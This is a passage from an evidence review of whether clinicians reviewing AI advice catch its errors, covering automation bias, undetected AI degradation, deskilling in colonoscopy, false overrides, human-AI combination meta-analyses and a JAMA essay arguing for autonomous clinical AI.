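How well participants recognise wrong advice may also depend on whether the task is part of their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of automation bias was much weaker, or absent, in studies where experts did tasks from their own field. Many of the studies with stronger evidence used online workers with no knowledge of the task or stake in it. This is a reason to give little weight here to experiments on the general public, but not to dismiss the results from radiologists reading mammograms or primary care doctors looking at eardrums, since these are ordinary tasks for them.

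Clinical AI could help less experienced clinicians most, because it can supply knowledge they lack. A general doctor with no specialist nearby, for example, has more to gain from an AI's specialist advice, but is also less likely to notice when that advice is wrong.

### What makes an error hard to recognise

Some errors are hard to recognise because they sound right. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review article, describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which cardiac surgeons rated the answers of five LLMs to 15 complex cases, then rated them again after seeing reference answers from experts. The review reports that the surgeons changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% in the other direction. Most of the ratings did not change, but those that did suggest that a specialist can approve a plausible answer and see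 what is wrong with it only after comparing it with a better one, which clinicians don't have in ordinary use.

Checking advice also takes more effort in some cases than in others. Among the X-rays in Gaube and colleagues' 2021 experiment, wrong advice was especially damaging in two cases where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of a lung, places that doctors often overlook. In another difficult case, doctors could have found the right diagnosis by magnifying the image and adjusting its contrast, but those who accepted the advice after a quick look had no reason to make these adjustments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment outside medicine in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong annotation if correcting it took extra work or if they viewed AI more favourably.

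An error of omission can take more effort to find than an error of commission. If the software marks a healthy area as suspicious, the doctor can check that area, but if it fails to mark a tumour, the doctor has to search the whole image. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an earlier study in which wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had found without it.

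Sometimes the clinician lacks the information that would expose the error. In the eardrum experiment, participants saw each image for 30 seconds with a one-sentence history of a child with earache and a cold. The experts who determined the correct diagnoses also had clinical data and the results of tympanometry, a test of how well the eardrum moves. Assessing movement is essential for detecting fluid behind the eardrum, the diagnosis that participants most often got wrong when working alone. A doctor seeing a real child could test for it if the clinic had the equipment. Experiments with images or written cases may therefore underestimate what clinicians can catch in person. They are a fairer test of work like radiology and pathology, where the specialist often has little more than the image.

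Clinicians who accept wrong advice may still have doubts. In Gaube and colleagues' 2021 experiment, doctors were less confident in their diagnoses when these were wrong. The Swedish data suggest that such doubts come from the difficulty of the case rather than from partly recognising the AI's error. On the three images with wrong suggestions, participants' average confidence was 3.2 out of 6 both before and after they saw the suggestions, compared with 4.0 before and 4.3 after on the other images. A doctor who is unsure because a case is hard has a reason to seek more evidence, but no particular reason to think that the AI is wrong.

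### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A doctor may also follow a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter or from a senior colleague. On this view, if doctors in a trial do worse with wrong ChatGPT answers than with right ones, bad information is enough to explain the result, and doctors need not be especially susceptible to errors from machines.

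Testing this requires giving clinicians the same wrong advice under different labels, as Gaube and colleagues did in the 2021 experiment. People had written all of the advice, but half the participants read that it came from an AI system and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy under both labels, and the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality but relied on it just as much.

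This is good evidence for the objection, but it is not conclusive. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference between the labels. The advice was also short and written by people, so the experiment did not test the fluent reasoning that an LLM can now produce. A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used the same materials but only correct advice, and found that doctors were more accurate when the label said AI. They may have been more willing to follow an AI that had given them no bad advice. If so, they might also follow its first wrong answer more readily, but the follow-up could not test this.

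Even if labelling advice as AI or human makes no difference, an AI system differs from a colleague in when and how often it gives advice. Doctors usually ask for a colleague's opinion after looking at the case themselves, and they can ask how the colleague reached it. Software can show doctors an answer before they look at the case, and can do so for every patient. If it does, and it is wrong at the same rate as a colleague, a doctor who is equally easily misled by both will be misled more often by the software.

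The objection does apply to the word "bias". A wrong diagnosis after wrong advice does not by itself show that the clinician gave the advice more weight than the other evidence warranted. The clinician might have made the same mistake alone, as the lung pathologists usually had, or might have had weak evidence and sensibly deferred to a system that is usually right. In the eardrum experiment, the made-up AI was right on 86% of images and participants working alone were right on 64%, so always following the AI would have been more accurate than working alone. However, participants did not know the AI's accuracy, and some of the 174 correct judgements they abandoned may have rested on good evidence, though the data can't show how many.

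Studies also count automation bias in very different ways. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, counts every answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion, including those that the trainee would have given anyway. Rosbach and colleagues count only correct judgements that wrong advice overturned, but divide them by all assisted judgements. Hedman and colleagues' data show how much such choices matter:

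| What is counted | As a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers after a wrong suggestion | All answers after a wrong suggestion | 75% |
| Correct judgements abandoned after a wrong suggestion | Correct judgements that met a wrong suggestion | 54% |
| Correct judgements abandoned after a wrong suggestion | All answers after a wrong suggestion | 22% |
| Correct judgements abandoned after a wrong suggestion | All assisted answers | 3% |

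A newspaper could report any of these figures as the rate of automation bias. The 54% best measures how easily wrong advice misleads a clinician who would otherwise have been right. The 3% is closer to what matters to a patient who doesn't know whether the AI will be right, but it depends on the AI's error rate.

The share of errors due to automation bias can also mislead. The cardiothoracic review cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians assessed 200 cases of possible knee ligament injury. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. But the AI had reduced their error rate from 12.8% of cases to 3.6%, so automation bias led to errors in about 1.6% of cases. The AI prevented many more errors than it caused, and the share was large because few errors remained.

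A wrong dose does the patient the same harm whether the clinician accepted it through automation bias or sensible deference, but the cause matters for prevention. If clinicians give machines undue weight, a hospital could try to correct that attitude. If they follow wrong advice mostly because they don't know the right answer, changing their attitude will do little, and they need better evidence or better advice. The studies so far point more to a lack of knowledge, although the Swedish results show that clinicians also give up correct answers.

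### How far planted errors limit the findings

Wrong advice made up 14% of the suggestions in the eardrum experiment, 25% in Gaube and colleagues' 2021 experiment, 30% in the main part of the mammography experiment and 50% for the group with flawed advice in Qazi and colleagues' trial. In the vignette study with mostly nurses it was 52%. Researchers choose such rates because if an AI erred in 2% of cases, a volunteer who judged 20 cases would usually see no errors.

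Frequent errors might put clinicians on their guard, in which case these experiments overestimate how many errors clinicians would catch in practice. The vignette study gives some reason to doubt that this effect is large. Its participants learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right, and lost points for accepting a wrong one. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though the system was wrong more often than right. Most were nurses whose work may not include such diagnoses, so perhaps they knew the system was unreliable but could not tell which answers to reject.

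An experiment's results depend as much on which cases receive wrong advice as on how many do. Researchers can attach wrong advice to easy cases that nearly every clinician would get right alone, but real systems make more of their mistakes on cases that clinicians also find hard, as in the Barrett's oesophagus and lung pathology studies. Experiments that plant errors on easy cases will therefore tend to find more correct judgements overturned, and fewer shared mistakes, than would occur in a clinic.

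Experiments that plant many errors in the AI's advice also exaggerate the harm per patient. Wrong advice led participants in the eardrum experiment to abandon 32 correct judgements per 1,000 images, compared with about two per 1,000 readings for pathologists in the lung pathology trial. But the pathologists were no better than the eardrum participants at catching the AI's errors. In the 120 cases where the AI was wrong, they avoided repeating its diagnosis in only 27, and some of those 27 may have ended in a different wrong diagnosis.

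## Whether clinicians notice that a system has become unreliable

Most of the experiments in the last section lasted a session or two, and the researchers fixed the share of wrong advice beforehand. A hospital may use the same tool for years, and the tool may be right nearly every time and then get worse, perhaps because of a technical fault or because the patients or scanners no longer resemble those in its training data (data drift). The second premise of the argument for clinician review is that clinicians keep checking the tool's advice while it is reliable, and so notice when it starts to fail.

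### Why people check a reliable system least

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on people who supervise automated systems. It explains that people become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. They then give less attention to the task where they least expect a failure, usually the one a reliable system is doing.

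Checking a more reliable tool less often can be a sensible use of limited time. Suppose a doctor has ten minutes in a shift to check the outputs of two AI tools, each check takes a minute, and a check catches 40% of errors. Ten checks will catch an average of 0.4 errors if a tool is wrong 10% of the time, and 0.04 if it is wrong 1% of the time. If the two tools' errors are equally harmful, the doctor should spend all ten minutes on the less reliable one.

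Doctors learn how often a tool is wrong by checking its output. If a software update raises a reliable tool's error rate from 1% to 30%, a doctor who has stopped checking it may not find out until a patient is harmed, and perhaps not even then.

Trust in a tool can also reinforce itself, because clinicians judge the tool partly by the errors they catch. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases, and a clinician corrects 40% of its errors at first but only 20% after coming to trust it. The clinician then catches 20 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 40. The tool seems to have improved even though its error rate is the same, so the clinician sees even less reason to check it.

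Expertise doesn't seem to prevent complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person may not solve the problem. Their review is older than today's clinical AI, but their explanation, which is based on attention, does not depend on the kind of machine.

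### One wrong answer and a run of wrong answers

A clinician can catch an error without noticing that the tool is getting worse. A pharmacist who corrects one wrong dose protects one patient, but a pharmacist who realises that the software has started to get doses wrong can also protect other patients by reporting it and no longer using it.

A rise in a tool's error rate is harder to notice than a single error, because it only shows up in comparison with how often the tool used to be wrong. The hypothetical reviewer from earlier corrects 40% of wrong recommendations and wrongly overrides 5% of correct ones. If the AI errs 2% of the time, this clinician overrides it 57 times per 1,000 cases (8 times rightly and 49 times wrongly). If its error rate triples to 6%, they override it 71 times (24 rightly and 47 wrongly). Because the clinician doesn't know which overrides are right, the AI seems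 to them to have gone from being wrong about six times in 100 cases to about seven. Few people would notice that change without keeping count.

In general, the clinician disagrees with the AI in a share $ed + (1-e)f$ of cases. Each extra percentage point of AI error raises this share by only $d-f$ points, or 0.35 here. If a clinician is poor at telling right outputs from wrong ones, $d$ is close to $f$, and they would disagree with the AI about equally often however bad it became.

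### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment tested whether doctors notice when an AI starts to fail. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced physicians. They listened to 40 recordings through headphones and classified each as normal or abnormal, with an AI's answer to help them. The instructions described the AI as 96% accurate, but the researchers had edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third and none of the last. They had piloted the recordings to make the four sets of ten about equally difficult.

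| | First ten recordings | Last ten recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI | 90% | 0% |
| Accuracy of participants with the AI | 81% | 58% |
| Participants' confidence in their answers (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Participants' trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.0 |

There were only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one meant choosing the right one. In the last block, participants therefore rejected 58% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with about 50% for someone tossing a coin. By then, they were doing worse than without the AI.

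After the experiment, six participants (12.5%) reported that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) reported this. Well over half still had not noticed, and the higher figure may be somewhat inflated, because asking about changes suggests that there were some. After ten wrong answers in a row, average trust had fallen by less than half a point, to almost exactly the neutral point of the scale.

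The experiment should have made the failure easier to notice than it would be in a clinic. The decline was very large and happened over only 40 recordings. Participants had a single task and could replay each recording as often as they liked. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency arises when tasks compete for attention, so it may not be the main explanation here, and clinicians on a busy ward could do worse.

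Other features of the study made a change in the AI harder to notice. Participants had no patient to examine and no vital signs, and they got no feedback on which of their answers were right. They also had only ten recordings to learn how the AI behaved when it worked. A cardiologist who had used it for a year might sense a change sooner, or might have stopped listening closely. Accounting for participants' work experience and self-rated skill did not change the results, but the study included only 11 experienced physicians, too few to draw much of a conclusion about them.

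### Why participants doubted themselves

Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer. The accuracy of these first answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks, but participants' confidence in them did. Confidence was clearly lower by the third block, while trust in the AI was clearly lower only in the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led physicians to question their own judgement when they disagreed with it.

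In any single case, that would have been reasonable. Suppose that a physician is right 75% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and that the two make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the physician is

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.04}{0.75 \times 0.04 + 0.25 \times 0.96} \approx 11\%.$$

So the physician should usually defer to the AI if it is 96% accurate, but a run of disagreements is evidence that it is not. With an AI that accurate, this physician would disagree on about 27% of recordings. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they would disagree whenever they were right, which is seven or eight times in ten. If the AI were really 96% accurate, the chance of seven or more disagreements in ten recordings would be below 1%.

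The group that answered first could have noticed the decline by counting how often they disagreed with the AI. Only three of the 24 members reported it unprompted, and eight did when asked. They may have treated each disagreement separately and resolved it in the AI's favour, which is sensible for a single case but overlooks a pattern across cases. If so, telling clinicians how accurate a tool was in testing can make them slower to notice that it has become less accurate.

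### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

The experiment also tested cognitive forcing, which means making clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Someone who has already worked through the evidence is supposed to treat the AI's answer as a reason to reconsider rather than as a starting point. Schlicker and colleagues expected the group that answered first to override more of the AI's errors.

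Participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer were about as accurate over all 40 recordings as those who saw the AI's answer first. In the last block, the group that answered first was right 52% of the time, and the other group 65%. Every change of mind towards the AI in that block replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so participants who answered first must have given up correct answers they had just entered.

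The gap in the last block is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the margin of error on the 12.5-point gap is about 14 points either way. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. Participants who answered first met this mismatch while forming their own judgement, and it may have made them doubt that judgement more than they doubted the AI. The study can't separate the effects of the mismatch from those of the AI's total failure. The blocks also came in the same order for everyone, so tiredness may have contributed.

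The safer conclusion is that answering first did not help in this task. A later section covers other tests of cognitive forcing, some with different results.

### When the evidence is on the screen

The participants may have missed the decline only because nobody told them the right answers. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians did see what happened to each patient. The two experiments included 223 people on an online survey platform who said they were doctors, with an average of 11 to 13 years' experience.

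Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it did nothing. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

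| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 68 | 47 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions hid the AI's error. They gave the drug to more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so more of those patients recovered, about 65% compared with 48% of the others. A physician who compared only how many patients recovered in each group would have concluded that the AI was right. To see that it was wrong, they had to compare the treated patients in the two groups.

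That can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment about 70% of each group recovered and the gap between the ratings was just as large. Another possible explanation is that people remember the cases in which they gave a drug and the patient got better. Based on average treatment rates, there were about 16 such cases among the patients labelled highly sensitive in the second experiment and about eight among the others. In both experiments, physicians who gave the drug to more of the low-sensitivity patients also rated it as more effective for those patients, as this explanation predicts.

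The false labels would have harmed real patients. If the physicians in the first experiment had treated the patients labeled low-sensitivity as often as the others, about five more of those 30 patients would have recovered. Physicians who withhold an effective drug because of a label also lose the chance to learn that the label is wrong.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been sensible to defer to the AI. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. They could reasonably have assumed that someone had tested the AI on far more than 60 patients. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, too few to rule out a difference as large as the one the physicians reported. Deferring was harder to justify in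 the second experiment, where the average physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated. Both groups recovered at about the same rate, which was enough evidence to doubt that the drug deserved ratings of 47 and 68.

The AI's labels explain the difference of about 20 points between the groups, but not everything in the table. People often believe in useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, so physicians in the second experiment might have overrated the drug even without labels. The problem may also be trust in official-looking categories in general, rather than in AI. Neither experiment included a group that saw the same labels from a human source, and an earlier version with members of the public gave similar results without stressing that the labels came from an AI.

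In the first experiment, physicians with a more favourable attitude to AI did not follow the labels significantly more than others. After treating all 60 patients, the physicians still rated the AI as fairly reliable on average (3.65 out of 5). In practice, doctors know much more about their patients than these participants did, and would have other reasons to question a label. But they see outcomes weeks late or not at all, and seldom for 60 similar patients in a row.

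### When the skill itself declines

Clinicians who check as carefully as ever can still get worse at finding errors if they lose the skill through lack of use, which is usually called deskilling. Deskilling matters most for errors of omission, because a clinician who searches less well will miss more of what the software misses.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software can help by drawing a box around possible growths on the live video.

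In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues used records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software in late 2021. After its introduction, the software was on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

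The doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not change, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. The decline therefore seems to have been in less dangerous growths, although advanced ones were too rare to rule out a change.

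This was an observational study, and something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists for diagnostic examinations, which rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The new patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment did not capture. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for gastroenterologists, Zhou (2025) points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

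Results from the days with AI also give some reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, compared with 22.4% without AI in the same months and 28.4% before the software arrived. In an earlier trial, this software had raised detection by about a fifth, so one would expect a rate well above 28.4% on AI days if the patients had stayed the same. Either the doctors were searching less well on all days, or the patients had fewer adenomas to find.

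Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and they conclude that randomised trials may overestimate how much AI helps. These trials usually compare examinations with AI to examinations without it, and doctors who use AI on some days may do worse on the others. A hospital would also overestimate the benefit if it measured its doctors' unaided performance only after they had started using a tool.

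### Whether later studies confirm the loss

A Norwegian trial followed doctors before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, and none of these differences was significant. Three of the six did better after the software was taken away than before they had it, and three did worse.

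The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. That would also fit the timing, since doctors with decades of practice seem unlikely to lose a skill within three months. They could easily change how they look at the screen in that time, however, and an eye-tracking study that both teams cite found that people's eyes moved over less of the screen when the software was on. The apparent deskilling may therefore be complacency carried over to days without AI. The distinction matters for a hospital because attention may recover within weeks, but a lost skill needs retraining.

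The results may also differ because the Norwegian team counted only polyps of 5 mm or more. If the Polish doctors were missing mainly small adenomas, as the unchanged figures for advanced ones suggest, a similar decline might not have shown up in the Norwegian count.

A Japanese study fits less well with the idea of a temporary effect. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre for three years, with the software in half of the examination rooms. Like the Polish doctors, they used AI throughout, but their detection rate without it did not decline, and those who had detected the most adenomas at the start improved. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*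 (2025), calls the findings reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, interpret the Japanese data very differently. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI but only 16 in the equally large group with it. They argue that the software's boxes may draw doctors' eyes to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers answer that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors would hardly have missed them because of a box elsewhere on the screen. They think it more likely that the two patient groups differed. That seems the better explanation for growths of this size, but it also means that the patients were imperfectly matched, which weakens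 the study's reassuring result too.

The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse at unaided work is thin. Sánchez found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish one, which Budzyń and two co-authors called "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it. In one of those letters, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) question whether a decline would be a bad thing. When a tool takes over part of a task, clinicians may practise that part less and put the effort into something else, such as exposing more of the bowel wall to the camera. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that clinicians need when the tool is absent or misleading. But a clinician whose job is to review the tool needs those skills every day, because nobody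 knows in advance which output will be misleading.

### Trainees who never learn to do without it

Doctors who train with AI may never learn to do the work without it. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, describe a trainee planning treatment for a complex fracture near a joint. Traditionally, the trainee reads the scans, proposes a plan and defends it to a senior surgeon. If software supplies both the classification and the plan, the trainee may become good at verifying answers without learning how to produce them. An experienced surgeon can test the software's plan against years of cases, but a trainee may have nothing else to judge it against.

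This is an editorial's argument, not a finding, and the Norwegian trial is of limited use in testing it. The trial's seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% while they had it, and 36.3% after it was removed. But the three doctors who had found polyps least often at the start did only a small share of the last examinations, and the apparent gain from the first period to the last disappeared after accounting for which doctor did each examination. So the software helped them while it was on, but they seem to have learned little from it that lasted.

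The trainees did not get worse either, but one might have expected them to improve, since an average of about 17 months passed between their examinations in the first phase and those in the last. Perhaps they had already learned most of what they could from practice, since all of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Or perhaps the software slowed their learning. To find out, researchers would need to compare them with similar trainees who never used the software, and the trial had no such group.

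## Rejecting correct advice, and the case for removing the reviewer

The third premise of the argument for clinician review is that clinicians leave correct advice in place. When they reject correct advice, they make a false override, and clinicians who are very afraid of accepting wrong advice will do this more often.

The reason is that clinicians often have to decide without knowing whether the AI is right. Suppose a case has two possible decisions, and a doctor thinks the AI has chosen the wrong one with probability $p$. Let $A$ be the harm from accepting wrong advice and $B$ the harm from overriding correct advice. Overriding does less harm on average if $pA > (1-p)B$, which gives

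$$p > \frac{B}{A+B}.$$

A doctor who thinks that accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as overriding a right one should override the AI whenever $p$, the probability that it is wrong, is above 1/6. A doctor who thinks the reverse should override only when $p$ is above 5/6. If both see 100 cases in which the AI has a 40% chance of being wrong, the first will override all 100 and reject about 60 correct answers, while the second will accept all 100, including about 40 errors.

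### Distrust of algorithms

Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than human judgement. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found this aversion, and that it was strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

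A false override doesn't prove aversion to AI, though. In most of the false overrides in the Barrett's oesophagus study, the endoscopist had kept a wrong diagnosis made without the AI. Some may have distrusted the software, but others may have found their own reading convincing and would have kept it even if a colleague had disagreed. Clinicians' stated opinions of AI are also a poor guide to whether they will reject its advice. The radiologists in the 2021 chest X-ray experiment rated supposed AI advice as worse than human advice but relied on it just as much.

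A hospital that blames its false overrides on doctors' aversion to the software might try to make them trust it more. If the real cause is that doctors can't tell when they are wrong, more trust would reduce false overrides, but doctors would also accept more of the software's errors.

### When people add to an AI's accuracy and when they reduce it

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best-known evidence on this question. The meta-analysis covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, drawn from 74 studies that Berger and colleagues later re-examined. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a clinician does in review.

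The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | People with AI, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| People better alone | +0.46 | (the same comparison) |

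AI helped people a good deal, but on average people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The loss came from tasks where the AI was better. Even on those tasks, people did much better with the AI than without it. The two figures in that row add up to a gap of roughly 1.28 between the AI and people working alone, and giving people the AI closed 0.74 of that gap, a bit less than 60%.

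One experiment in the meta-analysis used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate in each:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the birds, the AI made 27 errors per 100 images and the final answers contained only 10, so participants must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 (63%). With the hotel reviews, errors rose from 27 to 31 per 100, so participants introduced four more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, review adds least where the software outperforms the staff, which is also where a hospital has most reason to want it.

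Most of these experiments were not medical. According to Medical Economics, at least 20 of the 106 were medical, and many of the rest tested students or people paid to do small tasks online. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are weak evidence about any particular hospital tool.

Berger and colleagues argue that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants the right answer after each case. Human-AI combinations did slightly better than the better of the two alone with this feedback (0.12) and slightly worse without it (−0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero, and no experiment tested feedback directly. The criticism is reasonable, but clinicians rarely get prompt feedback either, so the experiments without it may be the better guide to what happens in a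 clinic.

A newer analysis suggests that generative AI has not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for experiments on people working with generative AI and extract the results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (−0.35). The second comparison includes only the 54 experiments that tested the AI alone, and the loss shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. The researchers checked only a small sample of the agents' work.

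### What the medical studies add

In medicine, the evidence that reviewers reduce an AI's accuracy is weaker. In a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, Liu and colleagues found that teams of clinicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. This result is less damaging than Vaccaro and colleagues', because a team that fails to outperform the AI may still match it. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues also found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, and that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician and the AI worked in sequence.

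Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched four databases up to June 2025 and found only ten eligible studies comparing clinicians who used an LLM with clinicians who didn't. Only two measured diagnostic accuracy in a comparable way. Their combined results suggest that clinicians were right 1.59 times as often with the LLM, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74. This range includes both a collapse in accuracy and an impossibly large gain, so the estimate is nearly useless.

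Two other studies scored diagnosis and management together, and in those the LLM raised scores by 4.88 percentage points (0.65 to 9.12). The prediction interval, the range where a new study's result would probably fall, runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. So the LLM probably helped in those two studies, but we can't predict from them whether it would help in another hospital. Clinicians also wrote better documentation with an LLM, although factual error rates remained high, at about 26–36%. In studies that also tested the LLM alone, clinicians using it did not always outperform it.

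*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 studies, gives a more favourable picture. Most of the studies reported benefits from combining people and AI, but the researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

### The argument for autonomous AI

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and his son Neal Khosla. The essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026), argues that AI working alone will probably provide better care than physicians using AI in work that depends on thinking and not on physical procedures. The argument has four steps.

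1. AI already matches or outperforms physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly and physicians who rely on it may lose skill.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
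4. Keeping physicians in the loop to correct the AI is therefore likely to make care worse in these tasks.

They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, and maybe many, clinical workflows by 2030, except in radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

Two of the four have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. These interests are a reason to look at how the four chose their evidence, though they don't make the argument wrong. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the four dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Newer models have since replaced those in their own evidence too. This probably helps their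 case on the first step, because the newer models are stronger.

Most of the evidence for the first step comes from written or acted cases. In 159 consultations with actors, expert physicians rated Google's AMIE system favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human physicians. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A 2023 randomised trial, however, involved real patients with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for those with standard care.

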